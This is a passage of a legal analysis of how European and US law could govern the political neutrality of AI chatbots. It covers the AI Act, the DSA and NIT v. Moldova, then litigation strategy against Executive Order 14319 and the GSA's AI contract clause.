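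| AI Act, Article 55 | Assess and reduce the systemic risks of the largest models | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Tell users they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce risks to civic discourse and elections | January 2027 for ChatGPT |
| AI Act, Annex III, point 8(b) | Manage the risks of systems meant to influence votes | 2 December 2027 |

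### What regulators have found so far

No European regulator appears to have fined a company over a chatbot's political slant. The Commission came closest to a dispute about chatbots and elections in May 2024, when it threatened to fine Microsoft for not handing over information about the risks of Bing's AI features. It was worried about invented facts and deepfakes, not political bias.

The best-known official finding on bias comes from the Dutch data protection authority, which compared four chatbots with two established online voting tools before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025. Its press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), reports that the chatbots' top choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56 per cent of cases, and in over 80 per cent for one chatbot. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election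 advice* (2025) adds that some parties, including the Christian Democrats, hardly ever appeared, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly.

The authority blamed this on the way chatbots work and did not think the companies had done it deliberately, according to TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*. The AI Act is hard to apply to accidental bias of this kind because Article 5 concerns purposeful techniques and point 8(b) concerns intended uses. The DSA's duty to assess risks is more promising because it does not depend on intent.

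University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Danish researchers gave popular models a candidate test from Denmark's 2022 election. All of the most popular chatbots favoured certain parties and leaned towards the centre or left of centre, whereas the Dutch chatbots had favoured parties towards the two ends of the spectrum. A chatbot that sent half its users to the far right and half to the left would look balanced on average but would not help a Christian Democrat. A European neutrality rule would therefore need a different test from the paired Democratic and Republican prompts that Anthropic uses.

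Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, reports that one in ten Dutch citizens planned to use voting advice from chatbots in the 2025 election, and that nearly 5 per cent of UK voters had used it before the local elections of May 2026. Euronews (2025) quoted a proposal that chatbots refuse to give voting advice, as they refuse to help build improvised weapons. This would end biased recommendations, but it would also stop a well-designed chatbot from helping people who would never read a manifesto.

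### What the Convention and the Charter allow

Any European state that went further would have to respect Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression in 46 countries, including some outside the EU. It covers companies as well as people, and the right to receive information as well as to impart it. A state may interfere with this freedom only if the interference meets three conditions:

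- it is *prescribed by law*, which means that the law must be clear enough for people to foresee its effects
- it pursues a legitimate aim listed in the article, such as protecting the rights of others
- it is *necessary in a democratic society*, which is mainly a question of whether it is proportionate to the aim

The European Court of Human Rights gives national authorities some latitude, called the *margin of appreciation*, in judging whether a restriction is necessary. It normally gives them very little when they restrict political speech.

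Article 11 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression and requires respect for media pluralism. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. Under Article 52, a limit on freedom of expression must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and be proportionate.

The Digital Omnibus applies this reasoning to AI. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. In a recital, the lawmakers call the ban a justified interference with freedom of expression. They note that, for intimate images, it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, and that developers of general systems need only take reasonable precautions.

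American courts have not yet settled whether a model's output is anyone's speech. The EU's lawmakers assumed that limiting what AI systems may generate interferes with expression, and asked whether they could justify the interference. A court might reject that assumption, but a European challenge to a neutrality law would probably be mostly about proportionality.

### The Moldovan television case

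The best precedent for a European neutrality mandate is *NIT S.R.L. v. the Republic of Moldova*, decided on 5 April 2022 by the Grand Chamber, the highest formation of the European Court of Human Rights. Moldova had adopted a new broadcasting code in 2006, a few years after journalists at the state broadcaster went on strike over pressure to favour the governing Communists. The code required a channel that gave one party airtime to promote its position to give other parties airtime in the same type of programme and time slot. This is a strict form of *internal pluralism*, the requirement that one outlet present a range of political views. *External pluralism* is the range of views across all of a country's outlets.

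NIT was a private Moldovan channel with national coverage and about a quarter of the audience. Its news favoured the Communists, who became the only opposition party in parliament in 2009. Between 2009 and 2011 the regulator sanctioned NIT eleven times for one-sided news, with warnings, fines of about €330, advertising bans and a five-day suspension. Courts overturned three of these sanctions on procedural grounds. In spring 2012 the regulator monitored the main news bulletins of all the national channels for five days, timing and comparing their content, and then revoked NIT's licence.

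The Court ruled against NIT by 14 votes to 3. As the research site Law and Pluralism explains, it considered Moldova's duties to set up a sound system for protecting pluralism and not to interfere unlawfully with a broadcaster's speech. States have wide latitude in how they secure pluralism, but the Court examined the safeguards more closely because losing a licence is a severe penalty. It noted that NIT had broken the rule many times and that it could distribute its programmes by other means, go to court and apply for a new licence after a year. It found no political motive.

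The majority admitted, in a passage quoted by Media Azi, that the policy was "rather strict". They linked it to the period before digital television, when Moldova had very few national frequencies and the authorities had a strong duty to ensure balanced news.

The three dissenters thought that NIT was biased but that the regulator had treated it unfairly. In their *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Lemmens, Jelić and Pavli* (2022), they objected that NIT's lawyer saw the monitoring results only on the day of the decision, and that the channel went off the air within 24 hours. They considered five days of monitoring too short, since a single week's events could distort the results. They also noted that NIT seemed to be the only national channel that gave prominence to the opposition, so that closing it in the name of pluralism left Moldovan viewers with a narrower range of views.

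### Whether the case extends to AI models

A government defending a neutrality law could argue that the European Court of Human Rights gives more weight to a medium's influence than to its technology. If three chatbots answer most of a country's political questions, their shared political lean may matter as much as that of three national television channels did in 2012. The Court regards the state as the ultimate guarantor of pluralism and lets it choose the means. The Dutch test would also support the government's case, as official evidence that voters are getting poor and lopsided advice.

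The developer's best answer is that *NIT* is a broadcasting case. Article 10 expressly lets states license broadcasters, but chatbots don't need a licence, and a shortage of frequencies doesn't limit their number. Newspapers are also very influential, but European states generally let them be as partisan as they like. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the Court upheld a ban on political advertising on television and radio because of broadcasting's immediate and powerful effect. It thought online information had less impact because people choose what to look at. Chatbot users have even more choice, and can ask for the opposing case in the next message.

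A breach of a neutrality duty would also be harder to measure for a chatbot than for a broadcaster. The Moldovan regulator could time how long each party appeared in a bulletin that was the same for every viewer. A chatbot gives each user a different answer, and the main tests of political bias rank the same models differently. The dissenters in *NIT* were already uneasy about rules "liable to open-ended and subjective enforcement". An undefined duty of neutrality for AI might not be clear enough to count as prescribed by law.

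These objections probably defeat a permanent duty covering every political answer. A narrower rule is more likely to survive them, because nothing in *NIT* limits internal pluralism to television. The majority hardly discussed the internet. Lemmens and colleagues criticised the majority for this, but agreed that broadcasting still needed careful regulation "at least for the time being".

### National impartiality rules

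Many European countries require broadcasters to be impartial, but few demand equal time for every view. British broadcasters must treat political controversies with "due impartiality", meaning impartiality that is adequate or appropriate to the subject and the programme. A documentary about vaccines does not have to give half its length to people who reject them. Moldova has become less strict. According to the dissenters, its 2018 code has no equivalent of the airtime rule that NIT broke.

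Germany's State Media Treaty, in force since November 2020, requires large search engines and social networks to publish the main criteria by which they choose and rank content. It also forbids them to discriminate systematically against other people's journalism without a good reason. A search engine could favour recent articles, for example, but could not secretly push down a conservative newspaper. Normally only the publisher concerned can complain, although regulators may act on their own in obvious cases.

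This rule probably doesn't cover a chatbot that searches the web and chooses which newspapers to cite, though a regulator might try to apply it. The treaty is about services that present other people's content without combining it into a single product, and a chatbot's answer usually combines it. Even if the rule applied, it would protect the newspapers without requiring a balanced answer, so a chatbot could treat every publisher fairly and still conclude that one party was right.

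### EU law as an obstacle to national mandates

A national neutrality law could satisfy the Convention and still conflict with EU law. Under the EU's E-Commerce Directive, an online company is subject mainly to the laws of the member state where it is established. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that Austria could not impose general duties about handling illegal content on Google, Meta and TikTok, which are established in Ireland. OpenAI also serves most European users through an Irish company, so a Dutch or German neutrality law might not apply to ChatGPT.

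The government could reply that the directive leaves room for national measures to defend pluralism. It would have to explain why the AI Act and the DSA, which are meant to replace differing national rules, had not already covered the matter. The EU could avoid the problem by legislating for all member states, but would have to justify the law under the Charter.

### Balancing instead of a near-ban

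In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the US Supreme Court said that correcting the balance of private opinion is not the government's job, whereas the European Court of Human Rights treats securing a range of opinion as a legitimate aim of the state and sometimes a duty. The Moldovan judgment's remarks about scarce frequencies resemble those in *Red Lion*, but American courts have confined that case to broadcasting, while European judges weigh each rule on its facts.

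This makes European outcomes harder to predict. In the United States, a developer challenging a statute can be fairly confident of winning once a court accepts that protected speech is at stake, but in Europe it would have to argue about how long the duty lasts, how large the fines are and how independent the regulator is. European courts also accept restrictions that an American court probably would not. In 2022 the EU banned broadcasts by RT France, a Russian state-funded channel, because of its propaganda about the war in Ukraine, and the EU's General Court upheld the ban as proportionate.

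Trump's Executive Order 14319 describes the answers a model should give, while the EU's DSA and Article 55 of the AI Act require companies to study the effects of their products and justify their response to those effects. The EU approach gives both companies and regulators more freedom, because neither law defines a healthy civic discourse.

### The complaint that EU rules are ideological

Some American officials say the EU is imposing its own ideology. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance criticised European technology regulation and said AI must stay free of ideological bias. In July 2025, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published a report calling the DSA a foreign censorship threat. They argued that global companies tend to apply one set of rules everywhere, so European demands limit what Americans can say. The same suspicion helps explain why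 US agencies may ask AI vendors about changes they made for foreign governments.

The Commission replies that the DSA does not specify which lawful opinions companies must remove, applies to European and American companies alike, and lets users contest decisions to delete their posts. This accurately describes the text. Neither the DSA nor the AI Act names an opinion that companies must suppress, whereas Trump's order names DEI.

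The critics have a better case about how officials might use such vague duties. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge of the DSA, wrote to Elon Musk shortly before Musk interviewed Trump on X. Breton warned about the spread of harmful content and reminded Musk of X's legal duties. The Commission distanced itself from the letter, saying it had not agreed to the timing or wording. An American court would ask whether such a letter was coercive. If a commissioner sent OpenAI a similar letter about ChatGPT's answers on immigration, the company could fairly complain that officials were using risk management to control opinion.

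### A law for election campaigns

Suppose the Netherlands passes this law: "During the six weeks before a parliamentary election, a chatbot that answers a question about a political issue must present the position of every party in parliament."

The government has a reasonable case under Article 10 of the Convention. Helping people cast an informed vote is a legitimate aim, the duty is short, and the chatbot may still present one position as the most convincing. Even the dissenters in the Moldovan case accepted that equal-airtime rules are not uncommon during campaigns. But they were referring to election programmes, while this law covers any "political issue", which could include a tenant's question about a rent increase.

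The law would require chatbots to summarise all of the roughly 15 parties in the Dutch parliament, so a simple question would produce a very long answer. The Dutch authority's test suggests that chatbots do not represent the parties reliably, yet millions of voters would receive these summaries. A new party with no seats could object that the law promotes its established rivals.

The government could fix most of this by limiting the duty to questions about parties or how to vote, and by letting a chatbot comply by linking to an independent voting tool that includes every party on the ballot. If the fines were also moderate and companies could go to court before paying them, this version would probably be proportionate. It might still be unenforceable against ChatGPT, because OpenAI could argue that only Ireland or the EU may impose such a duty on it.

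Developers would also have to be careful how they complied. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a chatbot that gives objective information about political parties can stay out of the high-risk category. One that also tells each user which party fits them best is a voter advice application, and from December 2027 it would have to meet the high-risk duties as well.

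## Bringing a challenge: grounds, standing and forum

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over Executive Order 14319 or the GSA's AI clause. A developer, reseller or user who sued would have to find a legal ground, show a real injury and choose between two kinds of court with different powers. A mistake on any of these can end the case before a judge considers the First Amendment.

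### What the procurement statute allows

Judges prefer to avoid constitutional questions, so a challenger would probably begin by contesting the president's statutory authority. *Executive Order 14319* (Trump, 2025) invokes "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" without naming a statute. The most likely statutory basis is the Procurement Act of 1949, which is meant to make government purchasing economical and efficient. Its main provision lets the president prescribe policies he "considers necessary" to carry out the statute, as long as they are consistent with it (quoted in US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, 2022).

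The best precedents for a challenger come from lawsuits over President Joe Biden's 2021 order requiring federal contractors' staff to be vaccinated against COVID-19. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits found that the order probably exceeded his authority under the Procurement Act. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the statute lets the president make the government's own purchasing more efficient, but not make contractors' workers healthier. The Fifth Circuit worried that a president with that power could order contractors' employees to lose weight. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate in 2023, but vacated its ruling after Biden revoked the order.

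These rulings would be little help in challenging a contract term that governs how an agency's own model answers. The vaccine mandate regulated contractors' employees, whereas a neutrality term describes the product, and procurement systems exist to choose products. The Eleventh Circuit has also become more deferential to presidents. In April 2026 it refused to block another Biden order, which requires builders on large federal projects to sign labour agreements with unions. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins 11th Cir. Case Defending Biden Project Labor Rule* (2026) reports that Chief Judge William Pryor emphasised the president's broad discretion under the act. The statutory argument would be much stronger against a clause that controlled a vendor's public chatbot, because the government isn't buying that chatbot.

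A vendor could also rely on competition law, which lets an agency include restrictive terms in a solicitation only as far as its needs or another law justify them. In January 2025, Judge Ryan Holte of the US Court of Federal Claims ruled for employers on seven contracts under the labour-agreement order. According to Construction Dive, he found the requirement anti-competitive. An agency buying a coding assistant might similarly struggle to justify requiring it to be neutral on abortion.

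A challenger should name the statute that the agency violated. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), Judge Rita Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had no authority to ban it from every agency. Anthropic had mentioned four procurement statutes only in passing, and Lin noted that exceeding statutory authority is not in itself a constitutional violation.

### Whether the GSA followed the right procedure

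The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, exempts contract matters from its public-comment rules. However, a separate procurement law requires an agency to publish a purchasing policy for comment in the Federal Register at least 60 days before it takes effect if the policy will have a significant effect outside the agency or impose significant costs on contractors. The agency may waive this requirement only temporarily, and only when urgent circumstances make it impracticable.

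The GSA would have been open to legal challenge if it had imposed its March draft. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) reports that the agency released the draft through a comment process for one group of contracts and at first allowed only two weeks for comments. The GSA planned to add the clause to existing contracts by "mass modification", according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026).

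The final clause is harder to attack. The GSA requested comments on a new draft on 17 June, and the Association for Competitive Technology (2026) submitted its views on 3 August. The clause became mandatory on 19 October, 124 days after the request. A challenger could still argue that the GSA bypassed required formal rulemaking by issuing the text as a class deviation.

The challenger could also argue that the GSA changed the text after the comment period. An agency may do this without seeking comments again only if the final version is a *logical outgrowth* of the draft, meaning that readers could have anticipated the change. Most of the changes helped vendors, but the June draft tied suspension to performance problems, while the final clause allows it "at any time". A vendor could plausibly argue that it had no chance to comment on that change.

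Winning this argument might only delay the clause. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* predicts that a formal rulemaking will follow, so the GSA could adopt the same words after another round of comments.

A dispute about diversity programmes may show how strictly courts will enforce these procedures. In March 2026, Trump ordered agencies to add a ban on "racially discriminatory DEI activities" to their contracts. Agencies began doing so after a memorandum from the council that writes government-wide purchasing rules, according to Arnold & Porter's *State AGs File Suit to Block Agency Actions Implementing DEI Executive Order* (2026). Nineteen states and Washington, D.C. sued in June, asking the court to cancel the agencies' actions. They complain of a "rushed" process, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *AG Clark brings lawsuit challenging Trump mandates on federal contractors*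 (2026).

### Who has been harmed, and when

A plaintiff needs standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The claim must also be ripe, meaning the dispute has developed enough for a court to decide it.

A vendor whose contract an agency has terminated easily meets both requirements. A losing bidder must show that it had a substantial chance of winning. Under the Federal Circuit's decision in *Blue & Gold Fleet v. United States* (2007), a bidder that objects to the wording of the solicitation must normally say so before bidding closes. A company that challenges the neutrality clause only after losing will probably be too late.

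A vendor that refuses to add the clause to an existing contract may have to wait to sue, because it loses nothing until the agency ends the contract, declines to renew it or stops placing orders. The GSA could shorten the wait by setting a deadline for accepting the change.

Self-censorship can also be an injury. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Supreme Court let an advocacy group challenge a law against false campaign statements before being punished under it, because the group faced a credible threat of enforcement. But in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative harm. A developer that retrains its model after an agency's written warning therefore has a much better claim to standing than one that retrains in response to the executive order alone.

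When a developer sells to the government through a reseller, each may lack part of a strong case, because the reseller holds the contract but the developer has the stronger claim that the model's answers are its speech. The plaintiff in *Percipient.ai v. United States* (2025) was an AI company that had hoped to supply its software as part of another firm's contract. The full Federal Circuit held that only actual or prospective bidders for a government contract may bring a bid protest. A developer that sells only through resellers would therefore probably have to bring a constitutional claim in a district court.

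A trade association can sue for its members if at least one of them has standing. A contractors' association with about 3,500 members is a co-plaintiff in the National Association of Diversity Officers in Higher Education's *Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which challenges the March order. Suing through an association would let AI vendors share the cost of a lawsuit and attract less attention from the government, their largest customer.

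The FTC's proposed policy on steering is hard to challenge under the APA, which generally allows challenges only to final agency action. An action is final when it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences, and a proposal does neither. Even an adopted policy statement would not bind developers, so a company would usually have to wait for the FTC to bring a case. It could sue earlier if it had evidence that an investigation was retaliatory, as Media Matters did.

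Suspending a model may not be a final decision either. After Trump banned Anthropic, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access to Claude "until further guidance". Lin rejected Anthropic's APA claim against the department because the record did not show a final decision, but the company won its constitutional claims against it. A vendor challenging a suspension under the GSA clause should therefore ask the agency in writing whether the suspension is permanent.

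Users have more trouble establishing standing than vendors. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's new answers would have to prove that a government contract caused them, much as the users in *Murthy* had to trace each deleted post to an official. A ruling against the contract might not help the user either, because the developer could still choose whether to restore the old answers.

A competitor might want the opposite ruling, that the GSA was too lenient. There is some precedent for this. Government Executive (2025) reported that a judge in Washington blocked exemptions from Biden's labour-agreement order because they "flatly contradict" it. A company that advertises its model as neutral could similarly argue that the GSA left out terms Trump ordered. It would still have to show that it lost business because of the omission, which would be hard if the agency had chosen its rival on price.

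### Which court to use

The Court of Federal Claims hears bid protests and claims for money under federal contracts. District courts hear constitutional claims and can stop an agency from following an unlawful policy, but they can't hear bid protests or enforce a contract against the federal government.

In two 2025 emergency orders, the Supreme Court moved some grant disputes out of district courts. In *Department of Education v. California*, it let the department withhold teacher-training grants while the case continued. The majority thought the district court probably lacked the power to order payment, because a claim to enforce a grant agreement resembles a contract claim. In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote for a split result. The district court could review the agency's guidance on which research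 to fund, but probably could not restore grants the agency had ended.

By that logic, an AI vendor would challenge the GSA clause or the budget office's memorandum in a district court, and seek compensation for a cancelled order in the Court of Federal Claims. A claim of viewpoint discrimination can keep a case in district court even when an agency has ended an agreement, as the Ninth Circuit's split ruling in *Thakur* shows.

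The litigation over Biden's labour-agreement order shows how this can split one dispute between two courts. Contractors won their protests before Judge Holte of the Court of Federal Claims, but the court said it could not vacate the executive order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Union Contracting Order Suffers Legal Setbacks But Endures*. Trade associations had separately asked a Florida district court to vacate it. Bloomberg Government's *Construction Groups Face Venue Problem in Labor Agreement Fight* (2025) reported that, on appeal, Judge Pryor told them their case "may very well belong in the Court of Federal Claims". The appeal judges nevertheless considered the associations' arguments seven months later, and rejected them.

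Filing in both courts is risky. A federal statute bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a case if the plaintiff already has a suit pending in another court over substantially the same facts. A vendor that sues in district court first may lose its chance to recover money in the Court of Federal Claims.

### What a court can order

A vendor will usually do better to challenge one decision than the whole of Executive Order 14319. *Moody* makes facial challenges on free-speech grounds difficult, and the Eleventh Circuit's labour-agreement ruling shows a similar problem with statutory ones. The Eleventh Circuit held that the labour-agreement order's exceptions might allow agencies to comply with competition law, whether or not they use those exceptions in practice. Executive Order 14319 gives agencies even more discretion, since it lets them accept disclosure as compliance and make allowances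 for technical limits.

A failed facial challenge can still help contractors if the court reads the order narrowly. On 14 October 2026, Judge Adam Abelson refused to block Trump's March order on DEI, concluding that it bans only conduct "already prohibited by federal law" (Wiessner, 2026, *US judge won’t block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors*). The challengers' lawyers welcomed this interpretation and said that Abelson had also limited the order to work on the contract that contains the clause. A similar limit on Executive Order 14319 would protect vendors' public chatbots even if the order stood.

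A vendor that wins may be the only one to benefit. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that district judges probably have no power to issue *universal injunctions*, which stop the government from applying a policy to anyone. Judges may give the plaintiffs complete relief, but no more than that. The Eleventh Circuit had already narrowed a nationwide injunction in the vaccine case. Morrison Foerster's *Eleventh Circuit Narrows Scope of Nationwide Preliminary Injunction of Contractor Vax Mandate* explains that contractors who had not joined the suit lost their protection, even though the court largely agreed with the challengers about the statute.

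The Court left open whether a judge can still use the APA to vacate an agency's rule, cancelling it for everyone. A vendor should therefore ask the court both to vacate the GSA clause and to stop the agency from enforcing it. Vacating the clause would leave the executive order in place, because the president is not an agency under the APA. Lin dealt with this problem by setting aside the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and also barring agencies from carrying out Trump's directive.

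Neither remedy guarantees a sale. Lin left agencies free to end their contracts with Anthropic for lawful reasons. The law firm Pillsbury describes a case in which the Court of Federal Claims found that an executive order did not excuse the Internal Revenue Service from competition rules, but declined to block the contract. The judge instead gave the agency 30 days to justify its choice again or make a new decision.

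### Why vendors may prefer to comply

A vendor can probably satisfy most of the current rules by handing over documents and adding a system prompt, which costs far less than a lawsuit. In court, the government could demand internal records about how the vendor trains its model to discuss politics. Claiming the model's answers as its own speech could also hurt the vendor in later liability suits.

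Anthropic sued because it expected to lose billions of dollars. It went to court ten days after Trump's ban, obtained a temporary injunction 17 days later and won its main ruling after just under six months. Six months is fast for litigation, but long enough for a developer to replace the model in dispute. Anthropic's loss in the D.C. Circuit will probably make other vendors even more cautious.

Vendors can also try to influence the rules by commenting on them, which is cheaper than suing. Their comments helped persuade the GSA to soften its clause, and they can comment again during the formal rulemaking. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, told Will that parts of the final text could still keep companies out of the government market, so it has reason to try lobbying before litigation.

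Complying carries its own risks if a vendor promises too much. Arnold & Porter noted that the Justice Department announced its first DEI-related False Claims Act settlement, with IBM, in April 2026. A vendor that certifies its model as "ideologically neutral" to avoid an argument could later have to defend that claim in court. Describing the tests it ran and their results would be safer.

### From clause to lawsuit

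Suppose a vendor accepts the GSA clause in November 2026, and an agency then orders $8 million of access to the vendor's model for drafting reports.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | The agency finds "ideological content" in the model's answers and suspends it |
| 8 February | The agency gives the vendor 20 days to fix the problem |
| 1 March | The agency terminates the order for cause and demands $2 million in decommissioning costs |
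| 11 March | The vendor sues in a district court |

According to the termination letter, the agency's copy gave one-sided answers about immigration, and the vendor "continues to offer the public a biased model".

The vendor could have sued in February, but the agency would have argued that the suspension was temporary. The letter of 1 March is final, and its second reason gives the vendor a good constitutional claim, because the agency is penalising the vendor for a product the government did not buy. The vendor should ask the district court to stop the agency from considering the public model in this or any later purchase. If it asks the court to reinstate the order, the government will argue that the case is a contract dispute and belongs in another court.

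The vendor can separately dispute whether the agency's copy broke the contract. It has 12 months to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, but its district court case might block that suit under the bar on parallel suits. It can instead appeal within 90 days to the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, an administrative tribunal to which the bar does not apply. If the board finds that the agency had no good cause, it will normally treat the termination as one for the government's convenience. The vendor would then recover its costs and some profit on work already done, but not the profit it expected from the rest of the order, and it should not owe the $2 million.
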